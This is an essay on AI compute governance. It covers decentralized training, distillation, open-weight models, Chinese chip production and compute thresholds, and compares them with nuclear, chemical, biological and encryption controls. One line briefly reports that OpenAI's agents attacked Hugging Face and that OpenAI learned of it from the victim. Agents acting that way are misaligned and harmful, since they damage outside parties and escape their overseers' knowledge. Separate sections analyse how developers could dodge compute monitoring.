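Training spread across one company's large data centres is a modest problem for regulators. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but each site would be among the world's largest data centres. A regulator would mainly need the authority to count one company's sites together, as the new US rule on remote access does for linked data centres. If the sites are in several countries, the regulators there would have to share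 their figures.

Training over the internet is harder to supervise than training in a data centre, but the runs are much smaller. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest such runs by the end of 2025 used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute behind frontier models like Grok 4. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a later run in which volunteers who could join without permission helped train a 72-billion-parameter model. The model performs about as well as some older models trained in ordinary data centres. Training a model of that size takes roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens of data, so even a run on several trillion tokens would use far less compute than frontier models did.

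Slow connections between sites also waste compute. Splitting a run across eight sites reduces performance as much as losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as one. Matching a single-site run of 10^25 FLOP would then take about 17,000 H100s for 100 days instead of 2,900. A developer who spread out a run to avoid notice would have to acquire the extra chips, so a chip register might reveal the run even if a search for large buildings missed it.

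The compute used to train models over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the compute used for frontier training has grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers would have to find an enormous number of chips. But internet training could pass the legal thresholds long before it reaches the frontier. At its peak speed, the largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulation network Folding@home, would perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

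The current projects publish their work and have companies or organisers behind them, so governments can require those companies and organisers to document and test it. A ban would be much harder to enforce against thousands of participants in dozens of countries. For secret runs, Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or relying on intelligence agencies. He accepts that a capable opponent might defeat the traffic checks.

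### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also save compute by training its own model on answers collected from a stronger one, a method usually called distillation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy evidence, that distillation cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as mathematics.

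DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller models by training them on its answers. On a test of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. About 4 billion tokens of answers can be enough for this kind of training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that would take about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold. This excludes the compute used to train the original small model, which Alibaba had already trained and whose weights it had released.

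Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (November 2026) reported that more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents showed increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output, and concluded that this could undercut the chip controls. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times what a distillation of R1 needs.

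The American response has come mostly from companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and had no comprehensive policy on distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped customers from editing the history of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) says such safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic partly caused delays to Chinese releases, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The new limits on overseas data centres took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to know how much the safeguards contributed.

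Training compute is a poor basis for imposing duties on distilled models, because most of the relevant computing was done when someone else trained the original. Duties on the original developer work better. A government could require OpenAI or Anthropic to check who its large customers are and watch for mass copying, which both companies already want to prevent. They can also keep their strongest models private. None of this helps once a strong model's weights are public, since anyone can then generate as many answers as they like on their own machines.

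### Released weights

Open weights create the largest gap in compute monitoring. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a cluster of a few can run it. Modifying it takes little more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

How soon outsiders get a given ability therefore depends heavily on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have both measured this lag. AISI reports its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Digital Watch summarizes CAISI's in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

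| Source | Abilities tested | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, spring 2026 | General | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattack | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyberattack | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

The four-month and eight-month figures may differ because developers tune their models to well-known public benchmarks, which would make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. The lag also varies by task. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. But in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated, weakly defended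 company network, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this.

The original training runs are often too small to trigger the strictest rules. Leading open models released between December 2025 and January 2026 took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, which is below the EU's upper threshold. A run of that size would take about 1,200 to 1,700 H100s for 100 days, well below the size that satellites can reliably spot.

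A mandate on open-weight models has to apply before release, when governments can require tests and block publication of a model that fails. After release, they can still enforce rules against websites and companies, but rarely against private users. The voluntary American review of frontier models reportedly leaves out open models, so it doesn't cover the decision to release them (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

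### Chips made in China

Chip registers and export controls depend on the small number of companies that supply advanced chips to the rest of the world. Huawei increasingly works outside that supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the computing power Nvidia will ship this year.

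A regulator enforcing a threshold has to consider the absolute amount of compute, although the comparison with Nvidia matters for the race between the two countries. In theory, 880,000 H100-equivalents could do 30 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the data centre could finish one such run in 36 days.

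In practice, Huawei's chips are much less useful for training than this suggests. Half of the 2026 production is a chip designed for an early stage of answering users' questions. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese developers had used Western hardware for over 90 per cent of 130 language models released between 2017 and 2024. They also described Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented. One sign of change is that the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

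Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production for now. Huawei has relied partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even 1 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 shipments would be 230,000 H100-equivalents. American export policy could also make Huawei's production limits matter less. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

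Chinese chip production mainly weakens mandates that the United States tries to enforce alone. The Chinese government could monitor these chips fairly easily, because one company, SMIC, makes most of Huawei's processors, and CXMT is China's largest memory maker. An agreement that includes China could therefore use a Chinese chokepoint much like the one in Taiwan.

### Do the largest developers stay ahead?

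*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) is the best-known reply to the argument that more efficient training makes compute monitoring useless. Greater efficiency lets developers with little compute reach abilities that used to be too expensive (the access effect), but it also lets developers with a lot of compute build something better (the performance effect). The largest investors therefore still reach a new ability first.

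Suppose two developers have the same algorithms, but one has a hundred times as much compute. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the smaller developer reaches each capability two years after the larger one. Faster improvement would shorten the delay but wouldn't change who comes first, so a regulator watching the largest data centres would still see new dangers where they first appear.

Later evidence mostly supports this. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that compute is the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* found that the most important past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Moonshot expects that losing all overseas computing would stretch the interval between its major releases from six months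 to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The compute used to train a single model is a less reliable guide to its capability. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores about the same on Epoch AI's index as xAI's Grok 4, which was released six months earlier, but used perhaps a hundredth of the training compute. The compute estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks xAI used its compute inefficiently. Still, California's compute threshold covers Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

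The reply also doesn't address abilities that are dangerous regardless of how capable other models are. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, it doesn't become safer because a larger company has since built a better one. Whether the reply is good enough depends on whether a mandate is meant to detect dangerous abilities when they first appear or to prevent anyone from getting the ones already known.

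### Moving the threshold

Governments can lower a compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. Epoch AI's best guess is that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 within three years to keep covering models with the same abilities. It would then cover hundreds of models instead of a few. Some treaty proposals set very low thresholds despite this burden.

Lowering the threshold to keep covering a fixed danger conflicts with the earlier suggestion that regulators raise it as the largest runs grow, so that they deal with only a handful of companies. A government worried about both the frontier and the fixed danger would need two thresholds, probably with detailed supervision above the higher one and a lighter requirement, such as a standard test before release, above the lower one.

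Another option is to apply the duty to companies instead of individual models. A law could cover every developer that spends more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing, and apply to all its models, including small ones and those it never releases. California and New York partly do this with their revenue thresholds, but those apply only to developers that have already passed the compute threshold.

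Company thresholds remain effective as algorithms improve, because the leading companies keep spending more even as training becomes more efficient. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A regulator can check spending against audited accounts, which is easier than estimating FLOP from benchmark scores. A company threshold would also cover a large company that trains across several sites or distils its own models.

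A spending threshold that only the leading American companies exceed could miss some of the smaller companies behind the best open-weight models. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Someone who modifies those models at home would fall below any plausible company threshold. Company thresholds therefore suit duties to report incidents, protect weights and supervise internal testing, but they are a poor basis for a general ban on dangerous models.

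Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers will get around any single point of control. It recommends combining compute thresholds with limits on how people use models and checks on cloud customers. This would make evasion harder, though Chatham House accepts that gaps will remain wherever countries act separately.

### Using the delay

A mandate that only delays the spread of an ability still gives other people time to prepare. AISI describes the period when open models lag behind closed ones as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. For this to work, developers have to tell defenders what their new models can do, so reporting and testing duties are useful even when nobody can stop the technology from spreading.

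If the compute needed to train a given model falls tenfold each year, a model that first took 10^26 FLOP could be matched with 10^24 FLOP after two years. But an open-weight developer may release a comparable model within four to eight months. Defenders have only until the earlier of the two, so slowing the open-weight release would give them more time than monitoring small clusters more closely.

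Some defenders can use a few months well. Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the OpenAI break-in. Others can't act that fast. According to The Next Web, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Even a published fix can help attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

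## How well were nuclear, chemical and biological technologies controlled after they spread?

Governments agreed on treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons only after several countries had them. By then, civilian industries also used much of the equipment and knowledge needed to make these weapons, as is true of AI. Some treaties worked much better than others, and the reasons help predict which rules on AI could work.

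### Nuclear weapons and Kennedy's forecast

Four countries had nuclear weapons in March 1963: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy feared there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Gard, *JFK’s Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*, 2012). SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine nuclear-armed countries. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have joined the first four. South Africa also built six bombs but had dismantled them by 1991.

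The main nuclear treaty is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. It lets the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards (checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA). In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

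Safeguards are mostly accounting. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large and unusual plant. For each plant and period, inspectors calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to notice within a month if that much unused material disappears. This is easy at a small research reactor. But if a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the error can reach 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals. Estimates of computation based on power readings have the same weakness at large data centres.

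The treaty doesn't fully explain why fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than Kennedy forecast. Most of its members never tried to build a bomb, so their compliance is weak evidence that the treaty restrained them, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect. Taiwan and South Korea did try in the 1970s, and stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Argentina and Brazil look more like a success for verification. Each had an enrichment programme and feared the other's, but they seem to have been in an assurance game, in which each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In 1991 they agreed to inspect one another, and both later joined the treaty.

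### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let inspectors visit the sites it declared. Just before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA was still calling Iraq's compliance "exemplary" (Hymans 2014). At the time, Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium by four methods.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, the IAEA mainly checked declared material at declared facilities for twenty years, although the law allowed it to do more. But major parts of Iraq's nuclear programme were far from any declared site. Other parts were almost next to the inspectors, in buildings they had no right to enter during routine visits, as Australia's foreign affairs department, DFAT, points out.

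Iraq's defeat changed that. In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered inspections wherever its officials chose. IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) describes what followed. Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare, then nine days later listed some materials and facilities. In June, Iraqi officials kept inspectors out of two sites and drove equipment away, but the inspectors had photographs that pointed to secret enrichment. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July, less than eight weeks after the first inspection began. The agency had missed the programme for years. It succeeded in 1991 mostly because it could now enter any building and had the backing of the armies that had just won the war.

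Governments that hadn't lost a war would not accept such inspections, so they negotiated a milder version. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes the five-year effort that led to agreement in 1997. Countries that join the protocol give the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and let it look for undeclared activity, but joining is voluntary.

Progress since then has been slow. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the IAEA has concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries is in peaceful use, a finding it calls the "broader conclusion". The agency is still evaluating another 63 countries where the protocol is in force.

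Inspectors can also lose track of material they once monitored. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iran's known enrichment plants, destroying or badly damaging them, and Iran has not let inspectors into them since. According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, the only Iranian site that inspectors visited in the latest quarter was an undamaged power station. Nobody outside Iran can now account for its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

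### The Khan network and North Korea

Private traders spread nuclear technology too. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company that helped develop centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. He took the designs home and used them in Pakistan's bomb programme. From the late 1980s he and his partners sold designs and parts to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They ordered components from factories in several countries, including Malaysia, and shipped many of them through Dubai.

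American and British intelligence services uncovered Khan's network. In October 2003 they had a Libya-bound ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Pakistan's president pardoned him, and foreign investigators never got to question him. That April the Security Council ordered every country to outlaw this kind of trade by private persons, because many countries had not yet done so.

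North Korea is the only country that has joined the treaty, left it and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors did their job in 1992, when the IAEA analysed samples of North Korean plutonium and found that the country must have produced it on more occasions than it had declared. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the decision. In 1994 it froze its plutonium programme under a deal with the United States.

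The deal collapsed in 2002. According to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), North Korea started cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras on 22 December and ordered the inspectors out five days later. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. Members must give three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had served all but the last day in 1993. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test. SIPRI estimates that North Korea now has about 60 warheads.

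### Chemical weapons

Far more companies can make dangerous chemicals than can enrich uranium, and many have good reasons to. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for all its members, including the great powers. It regulates industry through three lists of chemicals, called schedules.

| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | A plant must normally declare production above |
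|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none outside research | 100 grams a year |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, used to make mustard gas | Some, such as in inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year for most chemicals |
| 3 | Phosgene | Large-scale, such as in plastics | 30 tonnes a year |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared plants. Companies can cover equipment or withhold documents that aren't relevant, as long as they show in another way that they are complying. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year across some 5,000 eligible sites, or roughly one per site every twenty years, though inspectors visited riskier plants more often. That rate is enough for most companies, since a plastics maker gains almost nothing from secretly producing a nerve agent. An AI developer that skips a required test may gain weeks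 on its rivals, so it would need more frequent checks.

Any member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No government is known to have used this power, perhaps because each fears that others would use it in return.

Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors watched them destroy all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. This is the largest verified disarmament in any of the three fields, although most of the eight had already decided they no longer wanted the weapons.

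Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. Foreign ships took away its declared 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, in the middle of a civil war, but Syria had hidden part of its programme. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed the Syrian government. Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate. OPCW members took away Syria's vote in 2021, a very small penalty for a chemical attack on a town. After President Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW suspected that there were more than 100 further sites to search.

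A permanent member of the Security Council can protect itself as well as its allies. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Six months later, somebody used a Russian-developed nerve agent against a former spy in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Western governments expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats, but no country invoked the short-notice inspection.

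Treaties bind governments, so they reach private producers only through national law. Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult with trained chemists among its members, built a sarin plant in the early 1990s. The cult killed eight people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. By that November the police had found traces of sarin's breakdown products in soil near the cult's compound, but they were still preparing a raid when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. At least 13 people died and thousands needed treatment. Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995.

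The Chemical Weapons Convention wasn't yet in force when Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, and its declarations might not have helped much. The attack used only about six litres of impure sarin. Making that much takes kilograms of precursors, and plants have to declare most of these chemicals only when they handle tonnes. But the cult had planned to make tonnes of sarin, and failed because its plant leaked and its product was poor.

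### Biological weapons

A government needs no rare material to make biological weapons. It can grow bacteria from a small sample in the same tanks used to make vaccines or beer. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. The treaty's negotiators accepted these terms partly because they thought the weapons had little military value.

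The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme around the time it signed. Tens of thousands of people worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. Some Western scientists believed them, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who investigated in the city after the Soviet Union fell. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped the victims' movements and found that most had been in a narrow strip that was downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat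 scientist, had already defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme, and President Yeltsin had admitted to it in 1992. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Its military laboratories stayed closed, and it faced no penalty.

Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that included declarations, visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would endanger defence and business secrets, and the talks never recovered. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) also blames disputes over export controls for the failure. Daley thinks the technology made all these disputes harder to settle, because legitimate industry uses nearly everything that a weapons programme uses.

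Inspectors can still find a biological programme if they have enough power. In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq discovered that the country had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to feed bacteria, though its hospitals needed only a tiny fraction of that. Iraq could not account for 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 it admitted to producing biological weapons. The inspectors used the same accounting method that the IAEA uses for plutonium. As with the nuclear discoveries, they relied on rights that Iraq had granted only after losing a war.

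Biological weapons have killed surprisingly few people, given how cheap the raw materials are. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. Aum Shinrikyo attempted an attack in 1993 by spraying anthrax from a Tokyo roof, but it used a harmless vaccine strain. Attackers' lack of skill has held them back far more than the Biological Weapons Convention has, which is less reassuring now that AI models can answer technical questions.

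### Why some controls held better than others

Daley draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the technology is embedded in ordinary industry. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. Military and civilian biotechnology are hard to tell apart, and biotechnology is deeply embedded in ordinary industry. Enrichment plants are closer to silos, and chemical plants fall between silos and biotechnology. This order roughly matches how well inspection has worked for each.

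Yet routine inspections rarely exposed the worst violations, though they did catch North Korea's false plutonium declaration. The first solid evidence of the others came from Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, spies in the Khan network, a defector from Biopreparat, and civilian deaths in Syria and Japan. OpenAI similarly learned about its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. Inspections still help because they force cheats to build everything separately and in secret, which is very expensive. No government is known to have secretly diverted a bomb's worth of material under IAEA safeguards.

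Whether a country caught violating the rules was punished depended much more on its friends and its strength than on how clear the evidence was. Iraq, Libya and Syria were weak enough for stronger countries to threaten, and all three gave up weapons. North Korea had enough artillery to devastate Seoul and a neighbour, China, that didn't want it to collapse. The Soviet Union and later Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council. The United States punished India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998, then lifted most of the sanctions in 2001 when it wanted their help.

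### An "IAEA for AI"

UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA in 2023. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested something closer to the American regulator of nuclear plants. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes an IAEA-like agency that would track the supply of AI chips, know where the biggest data centres are, and inspect them.

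The comparison with AI has strengths. Ansari points out that nuclear material, like AI chips, can be counted and comes from a few suppliers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear and chemical treaties as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. The scale is also manageable, since the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 facilities in 2024, and the world has at most about that many data centres above 10 megawatts. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assesses 24 of the agency's tools individually, which is probably more useful than debating whether to copy the whole agency.

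In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the model distorts the debate about regulation. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) also reject it in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. The Russian political scientist Vadim Kozyulin told Lenta.ru (2026) that a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify, because advanced work may be secret and AI spreads quickly to many users and systems.

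Kozyulin's objection is too sweeping for the largest training runs, which need buildings that are hard to hide, but it is much stronger once a model exists. Libya bought centrifuge designs and thousands of parts from Khan and still had not enriched any uranium when it gave up its weapons program, but someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Thresholds also last longer for nuclear material. Plutonium doesn't get more potent, so 8 kilograms has remained a usable threshold for decades, while a fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date because the same compute produces more capable models each year. For released models, biology is the closer comparison, and the biological weapons treaty has the weakest record of the three.

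The chemical treaty may be a better guide than the nuclear one for ordinary AI requirements, such as testing and reporting. It covers thousands of private companies, sets lighter duties for less dangerous products, and lets companies protect trade secrets during an inspection. Chemical manufacturers in the United States supported it. However, AI companies would have more secrets to protect, and so would armies that use the same data centres.

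Daley explains how this secrecy can undermine an agreement. If inspectors ask for more data to reduce their doubts, they may also learn how fast a rival can build up its computing power. The rival then offers less data, the doubts grow, and opponents of the deal demand more intrusive checks. Better analysis software can make this worse, because it extracts more secrets from the same records. The 1963 talks on a complete nuclear test ban stalled partly over how much inspection to allow. The Soviet Union would accept three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections.

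The IAEA reports violations to the Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes, rather than punishing them itself. The nuclear treaty also exempted the five strongest countries from its main ban. An AI treaty that made the same exception for the United States and China would leave out most frontier developers. One that included them would need the two governments to restrain themselves, and the nuclear treaty has done badly at getting nuclear powers to do that. Its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and SIPRI says the nuclear powers are expanding or modernising their arsenals.

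Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready for such a treaty. When the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for safeguards in September 2026, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected any "new global governance structure", according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China's ambassador used the meeting to promote open-source models. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that two months later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called for a global framework with independent oversight by the next year. Governments took six years to agree on the nuclear inspection powers that followed Iraq, even though they already had an agency, a treaty and an obvious failure to learn from.

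Scientists can develop ways to monitor a treaty before governments agree to one. An international group of experts spent two decades, many of those years during the Cold War, testing ways to detect underground nuclear explosions, and the 1996 test ban treaty used many of its ideas. Daley recommends similar joint trials for AI monitoring, in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies would measure what each method detects and what sensitive information it reveals. He wants them to work in short cycles because AI is developing too quickly for a twenty-year process.

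## How well were encryption, ozone-depleting chemicals and DNA synthesis controlled?

Rules on AI development often require companies to give up a lot of profit, while weapons treaties rarely do, because few companies want to make bombs or nerve gas. Encryption software, ozone-depleting chemicals and made-to-order DNA are closer to AI than weapons are, because many private companies in many countries have made money from them.

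### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper might have to try. Until 1996 the US State Department classed encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits as munitions, so companies needed a licence to export them, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The Clinton administration then moved control of civilian products to the Commerce Department, and companies could export 56-bit software if they submitted a plan to develop products with "recovery features", which would let investigators get the key.

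The rules did not limit what Americans used at home, so companies such as Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and a version with weak encryption for everyone else. The weak version used a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one in eight days using idle computers. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, a 40-bit key would take about three seconds. A fixed limit on key length went out of date for much the same reason that a fixed compute threshold does.

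Individuals were harder to control than Netscape. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP. Somebody put it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. Customs officials began investigating Zimmermann in 1993 for exporting a munition without a licence, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world had the program, and would have kept it even if he had been convicted. The rules also exempted printed books, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the source code of a newer version from legally exported books and turned it into working software.

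Courts also ruled against the government. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and sued when officials told him he needed a licence. A federal judge, Marilyn Patel, ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In August 1997 she found the Commerce Department's new rules unconstitutional too, and barred officials from enforcing them against Bernstein or anyone else who used or published his program. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she suspended that order two weeks later while the government appealed. Bernstein won again before three appeal judges in May 1999, but the court withdrew their opinion that September so a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, so the case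 never produced a binding precedent.

Meanwhile, foreign companies were selling encryption that American companies could not. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. They also found 512 foreign companies that made or distributed encryption products, and judged the foreign products about as good as American ones on average. One of these companies, Brokat in Germany, had grown from almost nothing to 250 employees in four years by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It had half of the European market for internet banking software.

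An American industry group that opposed the controls helped pay for the survey. The survey also counted products rather than users, and sales might have given a different impression. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which Hoffman and colleagues summarize, found that American software still dominated world markets.

That dominance is the main reason the controls had any effect. Most people used whatever encryption came with their software, and American companies with a lot to lose kept it weak in the products they sold abroad. According to the 1996 study, the controls might also have discouraged those companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. The Global Internet Liberty Campaign's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) called export controls "the most powerful obstacle to the development and free flow of encryption". The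 campaign wanted to abolish the controls, so it had no reason to praise them. The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad by several years, which would have made eavesdropping easier for American intelligence agencies. Nobody outside those agencies knows how much they gained. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weak keys designed to meet the export rules.

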